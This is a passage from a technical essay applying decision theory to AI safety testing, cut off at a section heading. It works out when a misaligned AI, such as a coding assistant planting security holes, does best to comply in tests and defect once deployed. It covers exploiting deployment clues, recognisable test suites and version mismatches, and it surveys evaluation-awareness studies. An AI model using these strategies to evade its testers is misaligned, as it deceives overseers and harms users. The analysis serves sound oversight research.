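Briggs reverses the bets to exploit a thirder who follows EDT. On Sunday, Beauty takes a bet that pays $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. When she wakes, she is offered a bet that loses $20 on heads and pays $5 on tails. EDT has her count $10 for tails, $5 for each of the two wakings, and she gives tails a credence of 2/3. The waking bet therefore looks fair to her, and she accepts it if offered an extra cent. She then loses about $5 overall however the coin lands. A thirder who follows CDT counts only $5 for tails and refuses the waking bet.

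Briggs also proves that the two matched pairs are safe from such traps. Agents of both kinds accept the same bets, because each multiplies the payoff in a course of events by the probability of that course and the number of wakings in it. The CDT agent includes the number of wakings in her credence, and the EDT agent includes it in the stakes.

The proof does not transfer directly to a tested AI. Briggs assumes that accepting a bet gives no evidence about how the coin landed and causes nothing except the stated payoff. In a test, the AI's choice helps to decide whether there will be any further episodes. Conitzer's positive result is similarly limited to *additive* games, in which choices do not affect later rounds and each choice adds its own separate amount to the total. He proves that in any such game a thirder who follows CDT earns as much as possible on average, while a halver who follows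 CDT sometimes earns less. Testing an AI is not additive, since one defection in a test makes every later choice worthless. The proofs about plans cover such cases, but they show only that the best plan is among the stable policies.

Conitzer is also wary of inferring from profits which credences are correct. In a variant of his three-wakings example, the researchers toss a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. If it lands heads, they use the payments above, and if it lands tails, they pay Beauty $100 each time she presses Left. She should clearly be 99% confident of heads, and with CDT she will then always press Right. If she were mistakenly 99% confident of tails, she would always press Left and earn more.

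This gives a partial defense to people who accept thirding on the evidence and EDT on other grounds. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends such combinations against Dutch book arguments and the charge that they count episodes twice. A defender can hold that credences should follow the evidence even when an agent with other credences would do better. But the calculations above still hold, and an AI that reasoned this way would depart from its best plan.

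### Episodes that are similar but not identical

EDT with halving also has a weakness. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, constructs a set of bets that EDT agents accept even though the bets together guarantee a loss, whether the agents are halvers or thirders. The argument requires that an agent treat her choice as evidence about what she does in situations that are symmetrical with the present one but not identical to it.

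A simple case shows how this can mislead. A user sends an AI a red task, a blue task or one of each, with equal probability. The AI handles each task separately and chooses A or B. If there is only one task, A scores 3 and B scores 0. If there are two, each choice of B scores 2 and each choice of A scores 0. An AI that sees a red task should assign a probability of 1/2 to there being a blue one as well, and the two credence rules agree on this.

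A CDT agent values A at 1.5 and B at 1, so it chooses A. An EDT agent that expects to treat red and blue tasks alike values B at 2 and chooses it, because if it chooses B, it expects to do so both times when there are two tasks. The expected payoff, calculated beforehand, is 2 for always choosing A and 4/3 for always choosing B.

Real tests raise this problem because their tasks usually vary. Suppose every episode in the basic model carries a random serial number so long that it never repeats. The number doesn't depend on whether the AI is deployed, but a run with eleven episodes is eleven times as likely to contain the number the AI sees as a run with one. A halver has to take that into account, and so ends up with a thirder's credences. Briggs points out more generally that irrelevant details can drastically change what a halver should believe, and counts this in favour of thirding.

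What the AI then does depends on which episodes it treats its choice as evidence about. If it regards its choice as evidence only about episodes with the same serial number, it behaves like a CDT agent with thirding and can keep to the best plan. If it assumes, reasonably, that it will act the same way whatever the number is, it behaves like an EDT agent with thirding. With one test, ten deployment episodes and u = 0, it would then comply 23% of the time instead of 50%. An AI that keeps to its plan when the episodes are identical could therefore abandon it when they differ only by a meaningless number.

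### Keeping to the plan by commitment

An agent that foresees a change of mind may try to prevent it by committing to a plan in advance. In *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, Halpern and Pass treat rational players as choosing their strategies before the game starts and being committed to them. Chen and colleagues' results apply whether the AI follows the best strategy because it committed to it earlier or because it chooses afresh in each episode with a combination that keeps to the plan.

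Commitment can be valuable to an agent with a mismatched combination. Before the first episode, an EDT agent with thirding that faces one test and ten deployment episodes can expect 2.5 from the best plan, at u = 0, and 1.78 from what it will actually do, so it should be willing to give up as much as 0.72 to bind itself to the plan. Once inside an episode, it values its preferred policy at 5.9 and the best plan at 4.6, so it would give up as much as 1.3 to be released. The tester has the opposite interest, because binding the agent to the plan raises the average number of defections from 1.78 to 2.5.

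A tested AI may have no opportunity to commit to a plan in advance. If it starts to reason only when an episode begins, it has no earlier planning stage, and the reset between episodes erases any resolution it makes during an episode. The commitment would have to be part of the system before the first test, for example as a disposition acquired in training.

An agent can also keep to the plan without a commitment if it evaluates its choices differently. *Imperfect-Recall Games* argues that an AI should judge a choice by its effect on the expected payoff calculated before the game, even when the choice covers only the present episode. Such an agent compares how much each policy would have been worth at the start, so it doesn't need to estimate the probability that it is deployed. It also doesn't need to form beliefs about situations it could never reach by following its own policy, where both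 credence rules would require dividing by zero.

This approach removes the mismatched combinations but not the difference between CDT and EDT. An agent that can change only its present choice may still get stuck on always defecting, because no single change raises the payoff.

Commitment may also be unnecessary. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* accepts that the driver evaluates his strategy differently once he is on the road, but denies that this gives him a reason to abandon it. The calculations for CDT with thirding support this, since the agent's expected payoff changes when an episode begins but its best plan does not. In the basic testing model, an agent using EDT with halving does not even change its evaluation.

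### Choosing an agent that will not keep to its plan

Chen and colleagues suggest that a tester could select how an AI evaluates choices, since this might depend on the AI's architecture. She might induce a combination that departs from the best plan, such as EDT with thirding.

In their main case, where the misaligned AI would rather stay undeployed than comply, this would help her. With u = −1, one test and ten deployment episodes, an AI that keeps to its plan passes 25% of the time and defects 1.88 times on average, compared with 14% and 1.24 for an EDT agent with thirding. An aligned AI is unaffected, because it always complies whatever its decision theory.

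If the AI gains enough from complying, the same choice would be a mistake. An AI with u = 0.5 that keeps to its plan always complies once the tester announces a single test, however long the deployment. An EDT agent with thirding always complies only if (1 − u)/u is at most N(N + 1)/(2(N + M)). At u = 0.5, the tester would need five tests to make this agent always comply if there are ten deployment episodes, and 142 tests if there are 10,000.

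A tester who does not know the AI's preferences therefore cannot know whether making it inconsistent would help her. She would catch more of the systems that dislike complying, but she might also cause a system that would have behaved well throughout to defect. CDT with halving does not make the well-behaved system defect, but it makes the one that dislikes complying more likely to pass.

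## When the tested system is not an exact copy of the deployed one

In the simplest model that Kovařík and colleagues consider, the tester runs one copy of an AI and then deploys another. In practice, a developer may test an early version and release a later one, or rely on results for a similar system. The deployed AI may then know that some other system took the test. Whether it should still act as if its own choice determined the test result is a form of Newcomb's problem, which philosophers have debated since Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

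### A forecast in place of a test

An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. It can take both boxes or only the opaque one. Earlier, a predictor that is usually right forecast this choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take only that box.

An EDT agent takes only the opaque box, because that choice is evidence that the million is in it. A CDT agent takes both boxes, because the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and the second box adds $1,000 either way.

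Testing an older version of an AI resembles Newcomb's problem, with the test result as the prediction, deployment as the million dollars, and defecting once deployed as taking the extra $1,000. But Newcomb's agent does not know whether the opaque box is full, whereas an AI that knows it is deployed also knows that the test went well. Defecting then can't be evidence that the test went badly, so EDT recommends defecting too. During an episode, the test therefore gives the AI a reason to comply only if the AI thinks its present choice might decide the result. At the planning stage, complying can still be worthwhile, because a policy that complies more often may be more likely to pass.

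Causal decision theorists object that nothing the AI does now can change a past test of another system. CDT agents tend to leave Newcomb's problem poorer, but the philosopher James Joyce answers that they make the best of the situation they are in. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) reply with a case in which a CDT agent could walk away but instead buys at an expected loss. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are 75% accurate. Whichever box the buyer takes holds $3 with probability 1/4, so buying loses 25 cents on average. But at most one box is empty, so before choosing, the buyer must think that at least one of them has at least a 50% chance of holding $3. Under CDT, that box is worth $1.50 or more,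 so the theory recommends buying it.

A causal decision theorist could say that a rational buyer would be unpredictable, perhaps by tossing a coin. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that a deterministic program cannot be unpredictable to a seller who has its source code. The case is therefore more pressing for software than for people. It shows that an agent can lose money by ignoring an accurate forecast, but not how the agent's choice could affect the forecast.

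### The agent as the simulation

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Scott Aaronson suggests how your choice in Newcomb's problem could affect what the predictor does. You could base your choice on anything, such as whether a childhood friend's name had an even number of letters. To predict you reliably, the predictor would therefore need a simulation so detailed that it amounts to another copy of you. While you are deciding, you may be that copy, and if you are, your choice determines by ordinary causation whether the predictor fills the box.

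A CDT agent with a credence of 1/2 in being the simulation expects taking one box to gain it half of $1 million and lose it half of $1,000, for a net gain of $499,500. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, points out that this works only if the simulated agent cares what the real one receives. An agent that cared only about itself would ignore the possibility of being simulated, since its choice in the simulation could not benefit it. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in an agent that is never sure whether it is the simulated one or the real one. The AI in the basic testing model meets the condition, because all its payoffs come from deployment.

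A less accurate predictor may not always run a simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) uses a coin toss to model a predictor that is right 75% of the time. On heads, the predictor fills the opaque box at random. On tails, it simulates the agent and bases the box's contents on the simulated choice. The agent therefore decides once on heads and twice on tails, just as Sleeping Beauty wakes once or twice. Halving gives a credence of 1/4 in being the simulation, and thirding gives 1/3. CDT recommends taking one box under either rule, because the million is much larger than the thousand. The stakes in a test are usually closer in size, so the credence matters more.

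### Testing one version and deploying another

Suppose there is one test and one deployment episode, and the AI is indifferent between complying in deployment and not being deployed (u = 0). With probability r, the tested version acts on the same policy as the deployed one. Otherwise it always passes, perhaps because the AI became misaligned only in later training. If the AI's policy is to comply with probability q, the tested version passes with probability 1 − r + rq, and the AI's expected payoff is

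(1 − r + rq)(1 − q).

The slope is 2r − 1 − 2rq, so the best value of q is (2r − 1)/(2r), or zero if r is 1/2 or less.

| Chance r that the tested version shares the policy | Best plan complies | Passes the test | Defections in deployment on average, counting failures as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 37.5% | 50% | 0.31 |
| 0.6 | 17% | 50% | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
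| 0.2 | 0 | 80% | 0.80 |

As r falls from 1 to 1/2, the AI defects more often, by just enough to keep its chance of passing the test at 50%. A tester who looked only at how often misaligned systems failed would see no change, even though the misaligned systems she deployed would go from defecting half the time to defecting every time.

CDT with thirding is still compatible with the best plan, as it is for exact copies, if the AI thinks it might be the tested version. At r = 0.8, an average run contains 0.8 tests that run the AI's policy and 0.5 deployment episodes. The AI's credence that it is in the test is therefore 0.8/1.3, or about 62%. Defecting gains 1 if the AI is deployed and loses 0.625 if it is in the test, so the expected gain and loss are both about 0.385.

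An AI that was certain it was the newer version would always defect. At r = 0.8 it would reach deployment only 20% of the time, so it would average 0.2 defections instead of 0.31, which benefits the tester. If u were 0.6, however, the best plan would be to comply every time, and the same certainty would raise the average from 0 to 0.2.

When there are many tests, the effect of a mismatch depends on whether it affects each test separately or all of them together. In the example of the coding assistant with 1,000 tests and 10,000 real tasks, suppose first that each test independently has an 80% chance of running the assistant's own policy. Its best plan is then to plant a security hole in about one task in 801 instead of one in 1,001. It still passes 37% of the time, and the company can compensate by running more tests.

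If the company runs all 1,000 tests on an older version, one difference between the versions can invalidate every test. An assistant that always defects passes with probability 1 − r, the chance that the older version does not share its policy, and then plants 10,000 holes. Its best cautious plan averages about 3.7 holes, so always defecting is better once 1 − r exceeds roughly 1 in 2,700. Even if the older version is 99.9% likely to share its policy, a misaligned assistant does best by always defecting. The company will almost certainly catch it, but a 0.1% chance of planting 10,000 holes gives an average of ten. More tests on the older version would not help, because a version that lacks the misaligned policy passes them all.

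### Resemblance without a copy

Two versions may also behave alike even though neither runs a copy of the other. Cooper and colleagues describe this with a *dependence function*. For each policy the agent might adopt, the function gives the behaviour the agent expects from another system. In the two-version example, the function is the straight line 1 − r + rq, but it can also be a curve.

The main example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Each does better by testifying, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual silence to mutual testimony. Theodora has to decide twice, forgetting the first occasion, and counts as silent only if she stays silent both times. If Dorothea stays silent with probability p, she expects Theodora to do so on each occasion with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Theodora would behave this way if, each time, she ran three simulations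 of Dorothea, followed the majority with probability 5/6, and did the opposite otherwise. Dorothea can therefore reason as though she makes seven decisions, six of them in simulations, and thirding gives her a credence of 6/7 that she is in a simulation now.

Dorothea's best plan is to stay silent with probability 0.88, which is stable under CDT. Always testifying is also stable, and so is staying silent with probability 0.36, the worst plan she could adopt. As with exact copies, she can follow CDT and adopt the best plan, but she can also follow it and adopt a worse one.

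Only some dependence functions correspond exactly to a fixed number of simulations. If the function has no jumps, a model with enough simulations can come as close to it as one likes, and the best plans in these models approach the true best plan. For smooth functions, Cooper and colleagues also propose a rule that needs no simulations, which they call *generalised generalised thirding*. (Generalised thirding is their name for ordinary thirding.)

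The rule gives each system a weight w and specifies how the agent's choice would affect that system's behaviour. Let F(q) be the dependence function, and let t(q′) be the behaviour that the agent would expect from the other system if it chose q′ while in that system's place. The weight and t must reproduce the effect of a small step e from q towards q′:

F(q + e(q′ − q)) ≈ F(q) + e × w × [t(q′) − F(q)].

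The agent's credence that it is in a given system's place is proportional to w times the expected number of times that system acts. Cooper and colleagues prove that if the dependence function is smooth, every best plan is stable for a CDT agent that sets its credences this way.

The rule allows many different weights. In the two-version example, with r = 0.8 and q = 0.375, all of the following models support the same plan. The deployed system has a weight of 1 in all of them.

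| Model of the tested version | Credence in being tested | How much complying there raises the chance of passing | Expected gain and loss from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the AI's policy in 80% of cases | 62% | From 0 to 100% | 0.385 each |
| Weight of 1 | 67% | From 20% to 100% | 0.333 each |
| Weight of 2 | 80% | From 35% to 75% | 0.200 each |

A larger weight makes the AI more confident that it is being tested but reduces the influence it thinks it has in a test. The two changes cancel, so the weights do not affect which policies are stable.

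This flexibility also makes the credences hard to accept as beliefs. Nothing about the world determines whether the AI should be 67% or 80% confident that it is in the test. Cooper and colleagues say they are looking for beliefs that would justify good policies, and a causal decision theorist can object that policies should follow from beliefs instead. Cooper and colleagues also offer an independent reason for an agent to identify with an accurate prediction of itself. If something is sure to act exactly as the agent does, perhaps the agent should treat it as a copy. That reason is weaker for an older version of the AI that only tends to act in the same way.

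The method also fails if the dependence function jumps. In one example, a predictor poisons a bottle of wine if it foresees any chance that the agent will drink it. Drinking clean wine is worth 1, drinking poisoned wine −100 and not drinking 0, so the best plan is never to drink. But an agent that expects to follow this plan can infer that the wine is clean, and then it wants to drink. It might be inside the predictor's forecast, where drinking would lead the predictor to poison the wine, but this does not deter it, because the poison makes no difference if the real agent will not drink. Cooper and colleagues prove that CDT cannot support the best plan here under any rule that gives some credence to being the real agent and none to situations that cannot arise. An AI would face the same problem if its developer inspected its policy and added a monitor on finding any chance of defection, provided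 that the monitor punished defection severely and left a complying AI no worse off.

Shared randomness causes a different failure. Suppose the seller of the two boxes predicts the buyer by running one simulation, and the simulated and real buyers use the same random numbers. The best plan is to buy nothing. But at least one box looks worth more than its price, whatever the real buyer expects the simulation to do, so CDT recommends buying if the buyer gives any credence to being the real one. Two instances of an AI with the same random seed would be in this position.

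### Whether resemblance is enough

Neal accepts that a simulated agent should take one box but denies that mere resemblance justifies doing so. If you lived in a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, a predictor might achieve 80% accuracy using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores, without simulating you. Your choice and the forecast would be correlated because you share a background with people whose choices the predictor has studied. Neal argues that if you knew exactly how that background had influenced you, you would clearly take both boxes. Since this is true whatever the influence was, you should also take both when you don't know.

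The philosopher Arif Ahmed disputes the last step. He argues that your choice is evidence about what is in the box only until you learn about the influence, so the rational choice can change once you do. Neal replies that an EDT agent would then pay to find out about the influence and take both boxes whatever it learned, which seems irrational.

By Neal's reasoning, an AI should not treat its choice as determining the result of a test on a system that only resembles it. Neal does not apply this conclusion to AI directly. He notes that a predictor could copy a digital AI exactly, but leaves open whether an AI in Newcomb's problem should make the same choice a human should.

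Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, asks what would happen if someone changed how a whole population of agents makes decisions. The predictor's forecasts would change too if it detects the way an agent decides, or something that results from it, but not if it relies only on facts such as age and education. If the predictor would be more likely to forecast two-boxing for a population made to follow CDT than for one made to follow EDT, CDT earns more on average only when the difference between those two probabilities is smaller than the ratio of the small prize to the large one, which is 0.001 with the usual amounts. A slight causal effect of the way of deciding on the forecast is therefore enough to favour one-boxing, but a correlation without such an effect is not.

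The same question applies to two versions of an AI. If both inherited their way of making decisions from training before the test, a different way of deciding would have changed both the test result and the behaviour in deployment. If retraining after the test changed how the AI decides, the new policy had no influence on the test result. In the model above, r would then be zero, and a misaligned AI that knew this would do best to defect every time. In either case, the two versions might give the same answer to 80% of ordinary prompts, so a developer cannot determine r by comparing their outputs.

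## What changes when some episodes give themselves away

Suppose the tester again deploys an exact copy of the system she tested, but the episodes no longer all look alike. Kovařík and colleagues divide an AI's awareness of its situation into a general understanding of how its developers train, test and deploy it, and the ability of a single instance to tell whether its current episode is a test. The basic model rules out that ability. A real system may have some of it, and how much this helps depends mainly on whether the system can recognise tests or recognise deployment.

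### Clues that also occur in tests

Chen and colleagues let the AI observe one of finitely many signals in each episode. Some signals may be more common in deployment than in tests. A signal may also depend on earlier episodes, so the model covers an AI that keeps a faint trace of what it did before. In any test, whatever has happened so far, each signal must have at least some fixed probability ε > 0 of appearing, so no signal can prove to the AI that it is deployed.

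Under this condition, Chen and colleagues prove that if an AI would rather stay undeployed than comply (so that u is negative), its chance of passing still falls to zero as the tester adds tests. If u = −1, for example, an AI that complied more than half the time after every signal would lose more by complying in deployment than it gained by defecting there, so it would do better never to reach deployment. It must therefore defect at least half the time after at least one signal. That signal appears in each test with probability at least ε, so the AI fails each test with probability at least ε/2 and passes all N with probability at most (1 − ε/2)^N.

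The guarantee can require many tests. If every signal appears in at least 1% of tests, an AI with u = −1 has at most a 0.7% chance of passing 1,000 of them. If the rarest signal appears in only 0.1% of tests, that limit rises to 61%, and the tester needs 10,000 tests to bring it back to 0.7%. An AI that could reliably count its episodes would break the condition.

Chen and colleagues also work out the best plan when there are just two signals, one suggesting a test and the other suggesting deployment. Let a be the probability that the signal is right in a test, and b the probability that it is right in deployment, both above one half and below 1. If b is greater than −u/(1 − u) and there are enough tests, the AI always complies when the signal suggests a test. When the signal suggests deployment, it complies with probability

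N/(N + 1) × [1 + u/((1 − u)b)] − a/((N + 1)(1 − a)).

With u = −1, 100 tests and a signal that is right 90% of the time in both settings, this comes to 35%. The AI then has a 0.12% chance of passing. Without the signal it would practically never pass.

If b is lower than −u/(1 − u), the AI dislikes complying too much to do so every time the signal suggests a test. Suppose u = −4 and b = 0.7, so that in deployment the signal wrongly suggests a test 30% of the time. If the AI complied on all those occasions and defected otherwise, it would lose an average of 1.2 per deployment episode from complying and gain only 0.7 from defecting. Its best plan is to defect whenever the signal suggests deployment, and also about a third of the time when the signal suggests a test. It therefore fails each test with a probability of at least one third, however accurate the signal is in tests.

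The proof does not cover the coding assistant from the earlier example, which is indifferent between complying and not being deployed (u = 0). If its signal is right 90% of the time, the signal indicates deployment nine times as often in deployment as in tests. By defecting only when the signal indicates deployment, the assistant can plant nine times as many security holes at the same risk of failing a test. It still passes 1,000 tests 37% of the time, but then plants about 90 holes in 10,000 tasks instead of ten. The company could offset this advantage by running nine times as many tests. For example, an AI with u = 0.1 complies every time if it faces nine indistinguishable tests, but with this signal it would take 81 tests to make it do so.

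A more accurate deployment signal can even help the tester. Chen and colleagues prove this for values of u between −1 and 0, many tests, and a tester who gains as much from a compliant episode as she loses from a defection. Greater accuracy makes deployment more valuable to the AI, which then takes more care to pass the tests. The tester benefits because such an AI, once deployed, complies more than half the time. The effect is small. With u = −0.5, 100 tests and a signal that is right in 90% of tests, raising its accuracy in deployment from 60% to 90% raises the chance of passing from 0.12% to 0.85%.

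### Clues that are certain

In another version, the AI either learns for certain where it is or learns nothing. It recognises each test with probability t and each deployment episode with probability d, independently of the others. When it recognises a test, it complies, because this brings deployment closer at no cost. When it recognises deployment, it defects, because this carries no risk. That leaves only the episodes without a clue, in which it complies with probability q. Its expected payoff is

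M × [t + (1 − t)q]^N × [1 − (1 − u)(1 − d)q].

Setting the slope to zero gives the best plan:

q* = N/((N + 1)(1 − u)(1 − d)) − t/((N + 1)(1 − t)),

or 0 if this is negative and 1 if it is greater than 1. If t and d are both zero, this is the formula for episodes that all look alike. A larger d makes the AI more careful when it has no clue, and a larger t makes it less careful.

For the coding assistant, with 1,000 tests, 10,000 real tasks and u = 0, the results are as follows.

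| Tests recognised | Deployment tasks recognised | Complies without a clue | Passes | Holes if deployed | Holes on average, counting failures as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 99.9% | 37% | 10 | 3.7 |
| None | 1 in 2,002 | 99.95% | 61% | 10 | 6.1 |
| None | 1 in 1,001 | 100% | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| None | 1% | 100% | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 90% | None | 99% | 37% | 100 | 37 |
| 99% | None | 90% | 37% | 1,000 | 370 |
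| 1,000 in 1,001 | None | 0 | 37% | 10,000 | 3,700 |

If one deployment task in 1,001 is recognizable as deployment, the assistant can plant as many holes once deployed as it would without any clues, but without risk. It complies whenever it is unsure, so it passes every test. Adding tests would not catch it, because more tests give it more reason to comply when it sees no clue.

Recognising tests helps the assistant differently, because a test it recognises no longer threatens it. An assistant that recognises 90% of 1,000 tests behaves as though there were only about 100. Its chance of passing stays at 37%, because it defects just enough more often in the remaining episodes to cancel its advantage. Once its recognition rate reaches 1,000 in 1,001, it can expect to miss only about one test. It then defects in every episode it doesn't recognise as a test, including all of deployment, so it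 passes only if it recognises every test, which has a 37% chance of happening.

If an assistant recognises 90% of tests, seeing no clue is evidence that it is deployed. By thirding, it should then be 98% confident of deployment, up from 85% when no episode is recognisable. It still complies in 99% of episodes without a clue, because a deployment is now worth 100 holes to it instead of ten, so it has ten times as much to lose by failing a test.

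### Which kind of recognition matters

If an AI is indifferent to complying, recognising one deployment task in a thousand is enough to make the tests harmless. Recognising tests makes them harmless only if the AI recognises nearly all of them. If it recognises fewer, the tester can compensate by running more tests.

The contrast is similar if the AI gets some value from complying. With u = 0.1, an AI that recognises 90% of tests but no deployment episodes will comply every time if there are at least 90 tests. If it instead recognises 1% of deployment episodes, it will defect in that 1% however many tests there are. Chen and colleagues point out that the tester cannot get full compliance in this case, but can still make the AI comply whenever it is unsure.

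An AI that dislikes complying needs to recognise deployment much more often. Suppose u = −1 and the AI complies whenever it has no clue, which is the only way to be sure of passing. Each deployment episode is then worth 1 to it with probability d and −1 otherwise, an average of 2d − 1. If d is below 1/2, this average is negative, so the AI would rather not be deployed on those terms. It therefore has to defect in some episodes that give no clue, and as long as it fails to recognise some tests, enough testing will expose it.

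An AI with u = −1 that faces 100 unrecognisable tests passes about once in 200 million runs if it recognises 40% of deployment episodes. At exactly 50%, it passes 37% of the time, and adding tests barely changes this. At 60%, it always passes and then defects in 60% of its real tasks. For any negative u, the threshold above which the AI always passes is −u/(1 − u), so an AI with u = −0.1 needs to recognise only about 9% of deployment episodes.

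If the same AI with u = −1 could recognise tests but not deployment, the tester would be in a much stronger position. Even if the AI recognised 99% of tests, it would have only a 0.2% chance of passing 1,000 tests.

These figures assume that the AI recognises each test separately. But the tests in a suite may share a style, so that an AI that recognises one recognises them all. The effect is then the same as when the tester runs every test on an older version. A chance of about one in 2,700 of recognising the whole suite is enough to make the coding assistant defect in every episode that contains no clue, however many tests there are.

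### How well models tell tests from deployment

Researchers usually measure how well a model can tell tests from deployment by showing it a transcript and asking whether it comes from a test. The standard score is the chance that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random deployment transcript, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and tested nine leading models on them. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model worked as an agent.

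*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated this work with 413 test transcripts, 333 deployment transcripts and 12 models. The researchers chose up to five questions for each model to bring out its ability, because questions that suited one model could lower another's score by as much as 0.08. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

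Models seem to be worse at recognising deployment than at recognising tests. In a separate comparison, Li and colleagues showed six models real coding sessions, and on average the models classed them as tests about half the time. Every model rated sessions run by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like deployment, but even these averaged 0.41 to 0.60, where 1 means that every answer was "test". On several benchmarks, three leading models gave average ratings above 0.83. The questions may account for some of the "test" answers, because asking whether something is a test invites the answer yes. The standard score largely removes that bias because it depends only on how the model ranks the transcripts.

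However, the standard score does not separate the two abilities. An AI that recognised 80% of tests and no deployment episodes would score 0.9, and so would one that recognised 80% of deployment episodes and no tests. Under the coding company's procedure, the first would plant about 18 holes on average, while the second would always pass and plant 8,000. To use the theory, a tester would need to know how often deployment contains a clue that her tests never contain, and she cannot work that out from a single overall score.

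A model that is told it is deployed may still suspect a test. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models whose instructions described a real deployment put the probability of a test at 15% to 55%. Without such instructions, their estimates were about the same or higher. This scepticism is reasonable, since a tester can put the same statement in a test.

### Realistic tasks and realistic surroundings

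A model may recognise a test by the task or by its surroundings, such as the simulated user and simulated tool replies. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They summarised the tasks from real coding sessions by staff at the UK AI Security Institute and had models carry out the same tasks in a simulated environment. They then showed models a real and a simulated session side by side and asked which was more likely to be a test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than guessing.

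When the simulated tasks instead gave the model an opportunity to sabotage safety research, all the models Souly and colleagues tried could distinguish those tasks from real sessions. High-stakes work is hard to imitate convincingly. They add that such suspicion need not invalidate a test. If models come to do the same sensitive work in deployment, they should be just as suspicious there. In the terms of the theory, the signal would then be as common in deployment as in tests, so the AI could not use it to tell which one it was in.

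Testers can also make the test environment more realistic. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes two methods. In one, the simulator drafts several versions of each step, revises them using comments from a copy of the tested model, and continues with the most realistic one. The other places the model inside the kind of software that coding agents use in deployment. Combining the methods improved realism more than either did alone, and compared favourably with spending the same computing power on more tests. The formula suggests why realism can be a good use of that computing power. Halving the share of tests that the coding assistant recognises, from 90% to 45%, would restrain it about as much as running five and a half times as many tests.

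### What models mention without being asked

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the question unprompted. Researchers therefore also search models' written reasoning and answers for remarks about being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) counts such remarks as one of four kinds of evidence that models behave differently in tests and deployment. Across their sabotage scenarios, Souly and colleagues found them in 26.5% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it. For a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. A remark need not mean that the model believes it is being tested, since the models often raised the possibility and later reasoned as though the situation were real.

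Later models do not show a single trend. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models did. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the Beam model mentioned it about as often in safety tests as in deployment traffic, except in a test of attempts to get round its safeguards. Comparing the two rates is more informative than looking at the tests alone, because a model that mentions being evaluated equally often in both settings is not distinguishing tests from deployment.

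A model's silence about being tested is harder to interpret. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that more than 93.9% of samples contained no remark about being tested, although the models' activations distinguished tests from deployment. The Beam report also warns that a model may be aware of a test without saying so. Checking for such remarks may become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that this model can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to put incriminating information there. The card lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment results.

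### Tests built from real usage

A more direct way to make tests resemble deployment is to build them from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI had stripped of identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They then asked GPT-5.2 to label its own conversations from three sources as tests or real usage.

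| Source | Labelled as a test |
|---|---|
| Real usage | 5.38% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% |
| Traditional tests | 98.9% to 100% |

GPT-5.2 mistook real usage for a test far less often than the models in *EvalDetectBench* did. The two studies used different models and questions, and Li and colleagues' comparison used coding sessions instead of ordinary chats, so neither figure shows how often models in general recognise deployment.

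Suppose the coding assistant used such a label as its signal. GPT-5.2 labelled 94.6% of real conversations as real, but only 1.1% of conversations from the least recognisable traditional test, so the label "real" was about 85 times as common in real usage as in that test. A thousand tests of this kind would therefore restrain the assistant about as much as 11 indistinguishable ones. In simulated deployment, the label was as common as in real usage, so 1,000 of those tests would restrain the assistant as much as 1,000 indistinguishable ones. This calculation assumes that the AI has no better signal than the label, which may not be true of an AI that looks for one.

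Remarks about being tested followed the same pattern. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of simulated ones and 26.8% of traditional tests for scheming. When asked directly, it labelled 99.99% of those scheming tests as tests, so it recognised many more than it mentioned.

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and services that change over time. Williams and colleagues took about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff and had another model imitate the tools' replies. At first, a model shown the real and simulated continuations together mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model also had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool replies and read-only access to outside services.

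Tests built from real usage come close to meeting Chen and colleagues' condition, because clues that are reasonably common in deployment will also appear in the tests. The method works less well for rare clues and for situations absent from past usage. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that its experiments cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one message in 200,000. An AI that defected only when it saw a clue that rare could defect about 5,000 times in a billion messages, but the simulation would probably contain too little evidence for OpenAI to estimate the rate.

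## When the tester also chooses strategically

So far the tester has followed a fixed rule, running N tests and deploying the AI only if it passes all of them. A strategic tester would choose the number of tests and the rule to suit her own aims, and she might break the rule after seeing the results. Chen and colleagues work out what she can achieve if she commits in advance, and how much of that she can still achieve if she can't commit.

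### What the tester stands to gain

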